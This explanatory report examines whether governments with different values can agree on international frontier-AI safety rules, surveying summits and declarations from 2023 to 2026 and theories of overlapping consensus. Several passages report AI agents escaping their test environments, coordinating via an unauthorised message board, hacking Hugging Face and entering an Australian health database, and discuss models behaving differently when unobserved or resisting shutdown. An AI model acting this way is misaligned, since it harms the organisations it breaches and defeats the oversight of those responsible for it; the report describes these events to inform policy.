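# Whether democracies with different values can agree on international AI safety rules, and how disputes over AI's economic gains affect agreement

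## The question, the actors and the agreements so far

Since 2023 governments have negotiated over how to keep the most capable AI models from doing serious harm. Many have agreed on paper that developers should test these models, tell governments what the models can do, and report serious incidents. But almost none of the international texts are binding, and the signatories differ from one to the next. Some governments hold political convictions that others reject, and some expect to earn far more from AI than others will. Either difference could prevent further agreement, and the two call for different remedies.

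In September 2026, the prime ministers of Norway and Singapore, the president of Kenya and the foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They wanted mandatory testing before release, independent evaluation and shared reporting of serious incidents. Norway and the Emirates have very different political systems, yet both supported the Call, while the United States, a democracy and home to several of the companies such rules would affect most, did not sign. Nor did China, as The Hague Insider noted in *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026). A day after the Call appeared, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. According to *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation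 on AI* (2026), a report from China's state news agency, Xinhua, he also refused to "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution".

Governments can disagree about AI rules because their values differ or because their interests do. A value disagreement is a difference over what is good, right or tolerable that would remain if all sides accepted the same facts and had the same stakes. For example, two governments with no AI industry to protect might accept the same study of how a chatbot shifts voters' opinions. One might still let the chatbot argue politics, as a matter of free speech, while the other would forbid it. A distributional dispute is a conflict over who receives the gains and who bears the burdens of an arrangement, even one that leaves every party better off. For example, two governments may both want a safety test for every new model, but each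 may want the tests done in its own laboratories, because the host gets the jobs, the expertise and an early look at the models.

The American position combines objections based on values with economic motives. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, quotes the administration's complaint that international efforts promote "cultural agendas that do not align with American values". It also describes an executive order on AI exports that aims to maintain American technological dominance. Foreign leaders tend to stress the economic motive. Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026), in *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*, an article for the Wall Street Journal, reported that leaders and their aides see the United States as reluctant to address the risks of a technology that drives its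 stock market and its growth. Speeches and plans can't show which motive is stronger, because a government has reason to cite both sovereignty and growth whichever concerns it more.

### Frontier models and the three kinds of safety rule

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at the time, so a model that was at the frontier two years ago may be ordinary now. The governments that signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) used a similar definition and worried above all about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. Frontier models are hard to regulate by purpose because their abilities are general. A model that can repair a hospital's software, for example, can use the same skill to find a way into it.

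The companies that build frontier models are based in very few countries, mainly the United States and China, the frontier host states. Their models also affect other countries. A company in California serves users abroad over the internet. If a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can copy them and run the model elsewhere. An AI agent, a model that acts through software tools with little supervision, can reach any machine with an internet connection.

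This last danger became real in 2026. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an article from a research centre at New York University, recounts how OpenAI's agents broke out of their testing environments in July, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share models. On 23 September Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Australia could not have prevented this by regulating Australian developers. That day the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, described to the UN Security Council a threat that "none can contain alone", according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Borenstein's *Is it 'killer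 robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (2026) summarised a UN science report as warning of a slight but real potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm.

The safety rules discussed here mostly concern evaluation, disclosure and incident reporting. Evaluation means testing a model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour. The developer, a government body or an independent tester may check, for instance, whether the model can break into a practice network, or whether it follows its instructions when it appears to be unobserved. Evaluation can stop a harm before it happens, but testers find only what they look for, and their results are hard to use in other countries if each country measures differently. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, therefore asked the Security Council for common standards for measuring capabilities, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance,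 global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

Disclosure means telling governments or the public what a model can do, what its known risks are and how the developer manages them. Without it, only the developer knows what its tests found. Some of developers' reasons for withholding information are good, since a full account of a model's abilities may help a competitor or an attacker.

Incident reporting covers problems that testing failed to catch. Someone notifies an authority or other states that an AI system has caused or nearly caused serious harm, so that others can look for the same fault in their own systems before it does more damage. This depends on a shared definition of an incident. If one country counts only actual damage and another also counts near misses, their records will not match. Bengio asked the Council for both a common definition and a shared reporting mechanism.

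### From declaration to treaty

Governments can put the same demand into several legal forms, with different consequences for breaking them. The weakest is the declaration, a statement of what governments believe and intend. A government that ignores its own declaration loses little beyond some credibility. In a voluntary commitment, a particular company or state promises to take a specific action, so outsiders can at least check whether it has done so.

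A technical standard specifies how to meet a requirement: which tests to run, how to score them, and what to count as an incident. Engineers and officials write standards in bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. Standards are not binding by themselves, but a law or purchasing contract may require compliance with one, which makes the committee's technical choices binding.

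National law binds companies under a country's jurisdiction and usually carries penalties. The European Union's AI Act works like national law across 27 states and requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, document them for regulators and report serious incidents. A treaty binds the states that ratify it, which normally implement it by passing domestic laws. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and contains no testing regime for frontier models.

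This ladder orders the forms of agreement by legal force, but a standard that every large customer insists on may have more practical effect than a treaty without inspectors. Still, governments tend to find the more binding forms harder to accept. A government can sign a declaration even if it expects to lose from the eventual rule, because a declaration can leave open who will pay, who will run the tests and whose products will be delayed. A long list of signatures on a declaration is therefore weak evidence of what the same governments would accept in a more binding form.

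### Which signatories are democracies

One widely used standard comes from the V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg, which counts a country as a democracy if it holds free and fair multiparty elections and its people have enough freedom of speech and association to make those elections meaningful. The country must also score above 0.5 on an index of electoral democracy that runs from 0 to 1.

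Norway, Finland, Canada, Germany and most other signatories of the Call easily meet the criterion. Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates clearly fail it, since voters there do not choose the government. Kazakhstan and Türkiye hold multiparty elections but fall short. Singapore also falls short, but its case is more contestable because opposition parties win seats there, despite tight limits on the press and public assembly. Kenya has scored close to the line in recent years, as has Sierra Leone, which signed the Paris Declaration of November 2026. The largest disputed case is India, a signatory at Bletchley. V-Dem's researchers moved it below the line in their 2021 report, and the Indian government rejects the classification.

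So the question cannot be answered by looking only at democracies. China is a frontier host state, and a rule that excluded it would leave some of the most capable models untested. It would also strengthen the main American argument for staying out. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, speaking to Zeff and colleagues, paraphrased Trump's view as "The only thing that matters is beating China in the competition." Autocracies also provide evidence about whether agreement on testing requires shared democratic values. If it did, the Emirates should not be able to sign the same agreements as Norway.

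### Bletchley, Seoul and what followed

The first agreement came from a summit at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023, attended by 28 countries and the European Union. The United States and China both signed the declaration. It stated that many AI risks are international and that developers of unusually powerful systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, which includes safety testing. It encouraged transparency without requiring it, and accepted that countries' approaches might differ with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", so a government with almost any view of AI could sign. On the second day a smaller group discussed safety testing, a more demanding subject. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and ten company names, but not China. Four major developers agreed at the summit to open their systems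 to testing before release. By late April 2024 three of them had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

The next summit, in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, went further. Sixteen companies from the United States, China, the Middle East and Europe signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to publish frameworks for measuring the risks of their frontier models and to set thresholds beyond which they would judge a risk intolerable. Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the declaration that the Australian government republished as *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). They also agreed on a network of government safety institutes, which the UK government said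 would share information about models and monitor safety incidents. On the second day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU adopted the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). China's government was not among them, although a Chinese company had signed the companies' commitments a day earlier.

Later summits drew more people, but Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) found in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* that the series still relied on informal structures, an ad hoc secretariat and an agenda chosen by the host. The table lists the main agreements up to early December 2026, with the EU's law for comparison.

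| Date | Agreement | Who took part | Does it bind? | Which of the three subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 Nov 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | No | Evaluation and disclosure, in general terms |
| 2 Nov 2023 | Bletchley statement on safety testing | 10 countries, the EU and companies; not China | No | Evaluation |
| 21 May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul | 16 companies, others later | No | Evaluation and disclosure |
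| 21 May 2024 | Seoul Declaration and network of safety institutes | 10 countries and the EU, including the US | No | All three, among the institutes |
| 22 May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU, including the US; not China | No | Mainly evaluation |
| 1 Aug 2024 | EU AI Act enters into force | 27 EU states | Yes | All three |
| 5 Sept 2024 | Council of Europe convention on AI opens for signature | European and other states, and the EU | Yes, for states that ratify | None specific to frontier models |
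| 11 Feb 2025 | Paris AI Action Summit statement | About 60 countries, including China; not the US or UK | No | None in specific terms |
| Aug 2025 | UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | UN General Assembly | No safety duties for states | None; the panel assesses evidence |
| Feb 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | Participants in the India summit | No | None as a specific duty |
| 21 Sept 2026 | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 20 states and the European Commission; not the US or China | No | All three |
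| 26 Sept 2026 | US–China channel for AI incidents | US and China | Political undertaking | Incident communication |
| 9 Nov 2026 | Paris Declaration on AI safety and security | 9 governments and 9 companies | No | All three |

The American record is hard to explain by a single cause. The United States signed at Bletchley in 2023 and again in Seoul, although it was already home to most of the leading companies, so its position as a host state can't be the whole explanation. It then declined to sign the Paris summit statement of February 2025, which China did sign, as MIA's *US and UK opt out of international call for regulated AI use* (2025) reported. A year later the White House adviser Michael Kratsios told the New Delhi summit, in remarks quoted in AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026), "We totally reject global governance of AI." The administration had changed between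 Seoul and Paris, which suggests that political conviction was part of the reason. The comparison is imperfect, however, because the money at stake had also grown and the texts were different.

Four days after Trump's UN speech, Washington and Beijing announced a communication mechanism for AI-related incidents and a dialogue on AI in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, Associated Press). So the administration will accept some international arrangements on AI, even with a government whose values are much further from its own than Norway's are. It seems to object to a narrower set of arrangements, perhaps those that would give states without frontier companies a say over American ones. A belief in sovereignty or a wish to keep an advantage would explain that objection.

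American companies sometimes sign international AI declarations that their government does not. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI all signed the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), but the United States is not among the nine governments listed as signatories. This is some evidence against the idea that the US government refuses only to protect its industry, though a company may willingly make a voluntary promise and still oppose a binding rule.

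The Call has broad support, but the 20 states that signed it gave up little by doing so. None of them is home to a developer on the scale of OpenAI or Anthropic, so most of the testing they demand would fall on other countries' companies. The signatories also said that countries in every region should have access to expertise and trusted evaluation, but they did not say who would pay for it.

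## Where democracies differ in values, and which differences touch safety rules

Suppose several governments draft a rule that developers must report every serious AI incident to all member states within three days, and one government refuses to join. It may believe that no company should have to hand its internal records to a state. It may expect serious incidents to be too rare to justify the paperwork. It may object because its own companies would file nearly all the reports, or because it suspects that other members would search them for weaknesses to attack.

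These objections come from values, beliefs about how likely a harm is, material interests, and distrust of the other party. Better evidence may settle a dispute about likelihood, compensation one about interests, and inspections one about trust. These remedies do little to resolve a disagreement about values, so negotiators have to narrow the rule or find a version that each side can support for its own moral reasons, which John Rawls called an overlapping consensus.

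### A test for value disagreements

A disagreement over values would remain even if governments agreed on the facts and had equal stakes, so one can test for it by imagining each condition in turn. If the government that refused the reporting rule would join after accepting everyone else's estimate of how often incidents will happen, the dispute was about likelihood. If it would join only once every member also had an AI industry of the same size, and so filed about the same number of reports, the obstacle was material interest.

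Disagreements over trust require an extra step, because trust depends on facts about the other governments, not about AI. If inspectors could show each member exactly how the others used the reports, a government that still refused would be objecting because of its values.

Nobody can run this experiment on a real government, but past events sometimes approximate it. A country may change leaders while its stakes stay roughly the same. A government may accept one text and reject a similar one, or raise the same objection in a field where it has no money to lose. The answers from such cases are still uncertain, partly because interests affect beliefs. A government that earns a lot from AI has a reason to prefer lower estimates of its danger.

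### What surveys find

Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* provides the broadest recent evidence on public opinion. Pew surveyed 28,333 adults in 24 countries between January and April 2025, and surveyed two American samples of 3,605 and 5,023 that spring. The countries include most of the large democracies but not China.

In the median country, 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited than concerned. About half were more concerned in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece, compared with 16% in South Korea. No more than three in ten adults in any country were more excited.

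These differences don't match what governments did. South Korea hosted the Seoul summit even though its public worried least. Of the six countries just named, only the United States did not sign the Paris summit statement of February 2025, and its government resists international rules more than almost any other, although Americans were among the most worried. If the American position rests on values, they are probably the administration's rather than the public's.

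People differed more over whom they trusted. In India 89% trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44% in the United States and 22% in Greece, even though Greeks and Americans were about equally worried about AI. A median of 53% trusted the EU to regulate AI, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. Pew found that this trust closely followed people's general opinion of each power, so many respondents probably knew little about these governments' AI policies.

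The two American parties show the same pattern. In June 2025, Pew Research Center found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. But in the March sample, 54% of Republicans and those who lean Republican trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats and those who lean Democratic. Much of the gap is probably because a Republican had just become president.

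The survey is limited evidence about values. One person may be concerned because they expect to lose their job, and another because they dislike machines writing novels, so an answer of "concerned" can reflect beliefs, interests or values. Pew asked about awareness, concern and trust, none of which measures support for a rule on testing or incident reports. The fieldwork also took place more than a year before OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems, and opinions may have changed since.

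*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), an older study, came closer to measuring values alone. Its website showed visitors a self-driving car about to crash and made them choose who would die, such as the passengers or the pedestrians, one person or five, a child or a pensioner. The site presented the outcomes as certain, and nobody stood to gain from their answers, so all visitors had nearly the same facts and stakes. It collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

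Visitors in most places preferred to save humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. But the strength of these preferences varied, and the researchers sorted 130 countries into three clusters. The Western cluster contained North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster, which included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, showed a much weaker preference for saving the young. The Southern cluster, which contained Latin America and France, showed a stronger one. The participants were volunteers, many of them young men, so the clusters describe the site's visitors better than whole nations.

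The differences still seem real, but they haven't stopped governments from making rules together. France and Germany fell into different clusters, yet the same AI Act applies in both. Japan and Saudi Arabia fell into the same cluster despite having very different political systems. Governments can require developers to test a model before release without agreeing on whether a self-driving car should spare a child or a pensioner.

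### Which differences change a safety rule

The United States and Europe differ most openly over speech. American constitutional law protects most false and hateful statements, while Germany punishes Holocaust denial. At the Paris summit, US Vice President JD Vance attacked the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to act on illegal content and to reduce risks such as disinformation. According to the transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he accepted that governments should protect children from predators online but objected to governments keeping adults from opinions that officials consider misinformation.

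These differences in values matter once governments add persuasion or disinformation to the list of dangers, but not for a test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. Under the EU's code of practice, developers should assess the risk of harmful manipulation, and an American official might see such a test as a step towards censorship. Governments could also disagree about incident reports. If a chatbot tells thousands of voters something false about a candidate, one government may call it a serious incident and another may call it lawful speech. Negotiators could avoid most of these disputes by limiting the shared list to physical harm and cyberattacks, but they would leave out dangers that some European governments take seriously.

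Differences over privacy matter less. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats control over personal data as a right, and the United States has no such general federal law. But Vance's main complaint was financial, that the GDPR costs small firms too much. For safety rules, the difference affects what an incident report may contain. Investigators often want logs of what users typed, and the GDPR limits the transfer of such logs abroad, so a shared rule would have to specify which details to remove. That seems manageable. When an OpenAI agent got into an Australian health database, other governments needed to know how it got in, which they could learn without seeing anyone's medical records.

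A deeper difference is over what to do when nobody knows how dangerous a product is. Under the precautionary principle, a lack of proof that something is harmful is not enough reason to allow it. Supporters of "permissionless innovation" would let people build and sell a technology unless someone shows that it causes harm. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, an article from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, praised the Paris speech as a rejection of the precautionary approach.

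This dispute is partly about likelihood and partly about values. Suppose two governments agree that a new model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster that kills 1,000 people, which amounts to one expected death. They also agree that three more months of testing would halve that chance, preventing half a death on average, but would lead to one death by delaying a useful medical tool. A government that adds up expected deaths would release the model now. Another that accepts the same estimates might wait, because it gives more weight to avoiding a disaster than the expected deaths alone would justify.

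A cautious government and a more permissive one could both require safety tests and publication of the results. They would disagree about what should follow from a bad result, especially whether the developer must wait for permission to release. This difference hardly affects disclosure, but it determines whether an evaluation rule can stop a product. It may also affect incident reporting, since the cautious government will want reports of near misses that the permissive one would ignore.

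Governments also disagree about the role of the state. The Trump administration prefers industry-led tests and standards, while the EU gives a public regulator the power to demand information and impose fines. This difference seems to affect only who runs the test and who reads the results. Two countries could run the same test, one in a government laboratory and the other through a private auditor, and accept each other's findings.

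The American preference for regulating AI by sector causes more trouble for shared safety rules. The White House adviser Michael Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, said that regulating AI by use and sector best helps adoption. Under that approach, a health regulator checks a medical chatbot and a financial regulator checks a trading tool, but it is unclear who checks the general model underneath, which has no particular use before release. The most serious dangers, such as help with cyberattacks, come from that general model. A purely sectoral system would therefore change what developers test, unless governments treated national security as one of the sectors.

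Open-weight models, whose weights the developer has released, change the technical content of the rules more than any other item in this section. A company can repair a fault after release or shut the model down if it keeps the model on its own servers, but it can't recall copies of weights it has published. Testing therefore has to come before release and cover what the model can do after someone removes its safeguards. Incident reporting is also harder, because the developer can't see what other people do with their copies.

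Yet governments don't divide neatly over openness as a value. The Paris statement favoured open models, and Kratsios promoted American open-source models in New Delhi a year later. Supporters talk about the freedom to study and adapt the technology, but countries without a frontier company also have an economic reason to favour open models, which they can use for free. If every country had its own frontier developer, part of this disagreement would probably disappear.

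### The Paris statement of February 2025

The best-known refusals by democracies to sign a joint AI statement came at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The version published by the Prime Minister of Canada lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission as signatories. The statement called for open, inclusive and safe AI, for avoiding market concentration, and for reducing AI's burden on the environment. It also mentioned gender equality and linguistic diversity and reaffirmed plans for a dialogue and a scientific panel at the UN.

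On safety, the statement praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. It contained no requests to test models, publish results or report incidents, so the United States and the United Kingdom were not rejecting a safety rule when they declined to sign. Some supporters of stronger rules also disliked the text. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reports that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, urged countries not to sign because it found the statement vague and unambitious.

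Reuters reported that the United States gave no immediate reason. CSIS wrote that American officials reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI, described the objection to the diversity language as widespread speculation. Vance's speech is therefore the main evidence of the American reasons, although he never discussed the statement's wording in it.

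All four kinds of objection appear in that speech. Vance said that AI must stay free of ideological bias and that the government would not let anyone turn American AI into a tool of censorship, which are claims about values. He predicted that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, which is a belief about consequences. He said that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments putting more pressure on its technology companies, which is a matter of interest. His objection about trust was that buying cheap technology from authoritarian states meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master", as quoted by the German broadcaster DW. Allies may now have similar worries about American suppliers, since Washington restricted foreign access to US models in 2026.

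Even without an AI industry, the United States would probably have objected to at least the diversity language in the Paris statement. The same administration was removing diversity programmes from the American government at the time, including from offices that had nothing to do with AI, so that part of the objection looks like a value disagreement. The complaint about foreign pressure on American companies looks like a dispute over interests, because it would make little sense in a country without such companies. But the statement put no new duty on any company, which makes interests a weaker explanation for refusing this particular text.

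A year later the same administration accepted another summit text, the New Delhi Declaration of February 2026. India's Ministry of External Affairs lists 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund as endorsers, including the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Russia and Iran. The declaration was also non-binding and described nearly all its initiatives as voluntary. It promised respect for national sovereignty and favoured voluntary, industry-led safety measures. It did not mention gender equality or the UN dialogue. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), a commentary from an American think tank, inferred that Washington may support voluntary cooperation even while it opposes formal global governance bodies.

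Neither text cost American companies anything, so direct costs can't explain why Washington refused one and endorsed the other. But the two texts differ in several ways. The administration may have cared about the words on gender and the environment, the UN's role, or both. Kratsios linked the two in New Delhi when he said that "obsessions" such as climate and equity become excuses for bureaucracy and centralisation.

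The British government did explain itself. In a letter to a member of the House of Lords, the minister Baroness Twycross (2025) wrote that Britain agreed with much of the declaration, but felt that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address the harder questions about national security. Britain thus claimed to want more substance, while the United States seems to have wanted less. Britain is unlikely to have objected to the green language, since it signed agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the same summit.

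If Britain's explanation was accurate, it had no disagreement over values with the signatories and only put more weight on security risks. Some doubted it. In the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said it was difficult to pinpoint what in the statement the government disagreed with. UKAI, a trade association, welcomed the refusal partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners. The government was also trying to stay on good terms with Washington during a dispute over steel tariffs. Downing Street denied following the United States and said it was acting in the national interest.

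Britain's later conduct fits poorly with its stated reason for not signing in Paris. It endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which says even less about how global governance should work and mentions security only in general terms. This time the United States had endorsed the text too. That doesn't prove that Britain followed the United States in Paris, since a government can relax its standards for a text that commits it to nothing. But a wish to protect its relationship with the United States would explain both decisions, while the demand for clarity explains only the refusal in Paris.

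Britain's position changed again in September 2026, when its new prime minister, Andy Burnham, said it would use its G20 presidency to broker a global AI agreement (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). Burnham belongs to the same party as the prime minister who declined to join in Paris.

### How the American position changed

President Joe Biden's government signed at Bletchley and Seoul, and in October 2023 he issued an executive order that required developers of the largest models to give the government their safety test results. In November 2024 his administration hosted the first meeting of the network of government safety institutes, in San Francisco. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. Three weeks later Vance told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

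The San Francisco meeting and the Paris speech were less than three months apart, and America's share of the industry can't have changed much in that time. The main new fact was that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had released a cheap and capable model in January, which had more to do with competition than with safety. The change of government is therefore the most likely cause, though values may not be the only thing that changed with it. A new administration depends on different voters, donors and companies, so the interests it serves can change even when the country's interests stay the same.

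Some of the work on testing survived. The administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which still convenes the international network, according to Brookings. Britain's institute also dropped "safety" from its name days after the Paris summit, becoming the AI Security Institute. This is fairly encouraging for negotiators because it suggests that a new government may reject an agreement's language but keep much of the technical cooperation.

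By autumn 2026 the American position had partly shifted. On 1 September a White House official said that Washington would press the G20 countries not to create new bodies to oversee AI (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). Canada had signalled that it would argue for a balance between innovation and public safety. On 2 September Curi reported that the US administration was divided over AI strategy (2026, *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop*). Later that month Trump told a gathering of AI executives that he favoured self-regulation over government rules (The New Indian Express, 2026, *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet*).

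On 19 November he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that people must manage very carefully (Hürriyet Daily News, *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’*, 2026). In Paris, Vance had shown much less interest in such dangers. The change came after the summer's incidents with OpenAI's agents and after the United States and China had agreed on a channel for AI incidents, so the administration seems to have revised its view of how likely serious harm is. It still opposed international regulators. At the same meeting, President Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

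News reports differ on what Trump rejected in Shenzhen. Hürriyet Daily News quoted him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation", while Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) reported that he warned against robust regulation. An objection to "globalist" rules concerns who makes them, so American officials could still run strict tests that other countries could choose to recognise. An objection to robust rules would also apply to strict tests in the United States.

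## How states can agree on a rule without agreeing on the reasons

Governments that disagree about values can sometimes adopt the same rule. For example, three governments might all support requiring developers to test, before release, whether a new model could help someone make a pathogen. One might believe it owes every citizen protection from avoidable death, another that its religion forbids recklessness with human life, and the third that an epidemic would threaten its hold on power. All three could vote for the test even though they could never agree on a preamble explaining why. The kind of agreement behind such a rule partly determines how much it constrains anyone and how long it lasts.

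### Overlapping consensus, modus vivendi and incompletely theorised agreement

The American philosopher John Rawls wanted to know how a free society could stay stable when its citizens hold incompatible religions and philosophies. His answer, in *Political Liberalism* (1993), was an overlapping consensus: citizens accept the same principles of justice, and each finds moral grounds for them within his or her own outlook. A believer may defend freedom of conscience because forced faith is worthless, and a secular liberal may defend it because people live better when they choose for themselves. Since both think the principle is right, neither would abandon it after winning a large majority. (Consensus here means shared support, not the negotiating rule that a text passes if nobody objects.)

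Rawls contrasted an overlapping consensus with a modus vivendi, which he compared to a treaty between two states with opposed aims. Each state keeps the treaty because breaking it would hurt its own interests, and each would pursue its aims at the other's expense if conditions changed. His historical example was religious toleration in sixteenth-century Europe. Catholics and Protestants both believed that a ruler should uphold the true faith and suppress heresy, so they would tolerate each other only while neither could win. One can tell a modus vivendi from an overlapping consensus by asking whether a party would still keep the agreement if it became much stronger.

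The legal scholar Cass Sunstein focused on judges and officials who have to decide cases despite deep disagreements. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) observes that people often agree on a particular result or a narrow rule without agreeing on the theory behind it. For example, people may support a law protecting endangered species because they feel a duty to nature, because the species keeps an ecosystem stable, or because a rare plant might yield a medicine. When citizens disagree about a case, Rawls looks for more general principles that they share, while Sunstein advises them to look for agreement on the details of the case. Sunstein also described the reverse, in which people agree on an abstract phrase such as "freedom of speech" but disagree about what it requires.

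The same agreement can fit Sunstein's term and one of Rawls's two terms, because Sunstein's describes what the parties leave unsettled and Rawls's describe why they comply. For example, a narrow testing rule could be incompletely theorised and also a mere modus vivendi, if governments followed it only because they feared one another.

Both men wrote mainly about citizens who share a constitution and courts. Rawls later argued, in *The Law of Peoples* (1999), that liberal societies and what he called decent non-liberal ones could accept the same basic rules of international conduct. But states usually have no court that can compel them, so an agreement that works among citizens may fail among governments.

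Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy in *Bridging the gap* (2021). Researchers were split between those working on near-term problems such as biased algorithms and those working on the long-term dangers of much more capable systems. Stix and Maas proposed that the two camps keep their own perspectives but cooperate on selected policies that served both. Independent testing would suit this approach, since an auditor with access to a model can look for both discrimination and dangerous skills. Rival governments have more to lose from such cooperation than rival researchers do, because a government that keeps a bargain others break may fall behind militarily, while a researcher may waste some effort.

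### The argument in four premises

The case for safety rules among governments with different values rests on four premises:

1. Some harms from AI are bad by every government's standards.
2. Governments can support the same rule against such a harm for different reasons.
3. A rule with this kind of support can be specific enough to constrain developers and governments.
4. The rule will hold when power, leaders or technology change.

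Someone who accepted only the first two would expect many declarations and few working rules, which is roughly what governments have produced since 2023.

### Which harms every government wants to prevent

The premise about shared harms is most secure for biological weapons. An engineered pathogen would spread across borders, and no government wants a private group to have one. More than 180 states, including the United States, China, Russia and Iran, belong to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. Loss of control is a similar case. It occurs when an AI system acts against the instructions of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it. Even a government that cared only about its own survival would have reason to fear that.

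Governments can agree to restrict a dangerous capability without goodwill if each expects to lose should it spread freely. This is plausible for a contagious disease or a system that nobody can stop. It is less plausible for cyberattacks, because a model that threatens a country's hospitals can also help its spies. Governments may also object to these dangers only in other people's hands. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then ran a huge secret weapons programme for most of the next two decades, which is a serious reason not to trust signatures.

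Governments are often the customers for AI surveillance. Risse, in *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights*, cites a 2019 count by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, that found Chinese AI surveillance technology in at least 75 countries. Governments that bought it to watch their own populations would be unlikely to see it as a shared danger. Agreeing on rules for AI in political persuasion is nearly as difficult, since some officials would like to use the same tools. Military AI is harder still because its purpose is often to harm an enemy.

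The November 2026 Paris Declaration, as published by the Government of the Netherlands, follows this division. Its signatories named loss of control and misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but did not mention persuasion, surveillance or military use. States can sometimes agree on military subjects, however. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments had reason to fear an accidental nuclear war, however much each valued AI on the battlefield.

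### When the reasons come back

Governments with very different politics can sign the same text. The difficulty comes later, when someone has to apply it to a case its drafters did not foresee. Officials will then interpret the rule based on their own reasons for supporting it.

"Safety" means different things in different countries. Since 2023 Chinese regulations have required public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so a Chinese safety test may check for forbidden political answers as well as dangerous chemistry. "Human control" is ambiguous too. If a police officer orders a model to list the people who attended a protest and the model refuses, one government might report a loss of control, while another would conclude that the safeguard worked.

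Negotiators can deal with some of these cases in advance by defining a loss of control as a model acting without authority or trying to avoid being shut down, and by stating that a refusal doesn't count. They could let a technical committee interpret the rule in cases that nobody foresaw. These steps answer much of the objection, though governments would then argue over who sits on the committee. The agreement would also need more detail than most governments have so far been willing to accept.

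### The Call for Control as a test

The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models shows that many states can agree on a rule without sharing reasons for it, though such an agreement may require little of them. According to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), a press release in Finnish, 22 leaders from 20 countries had joined by 21 September. One of the 22 was Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later.

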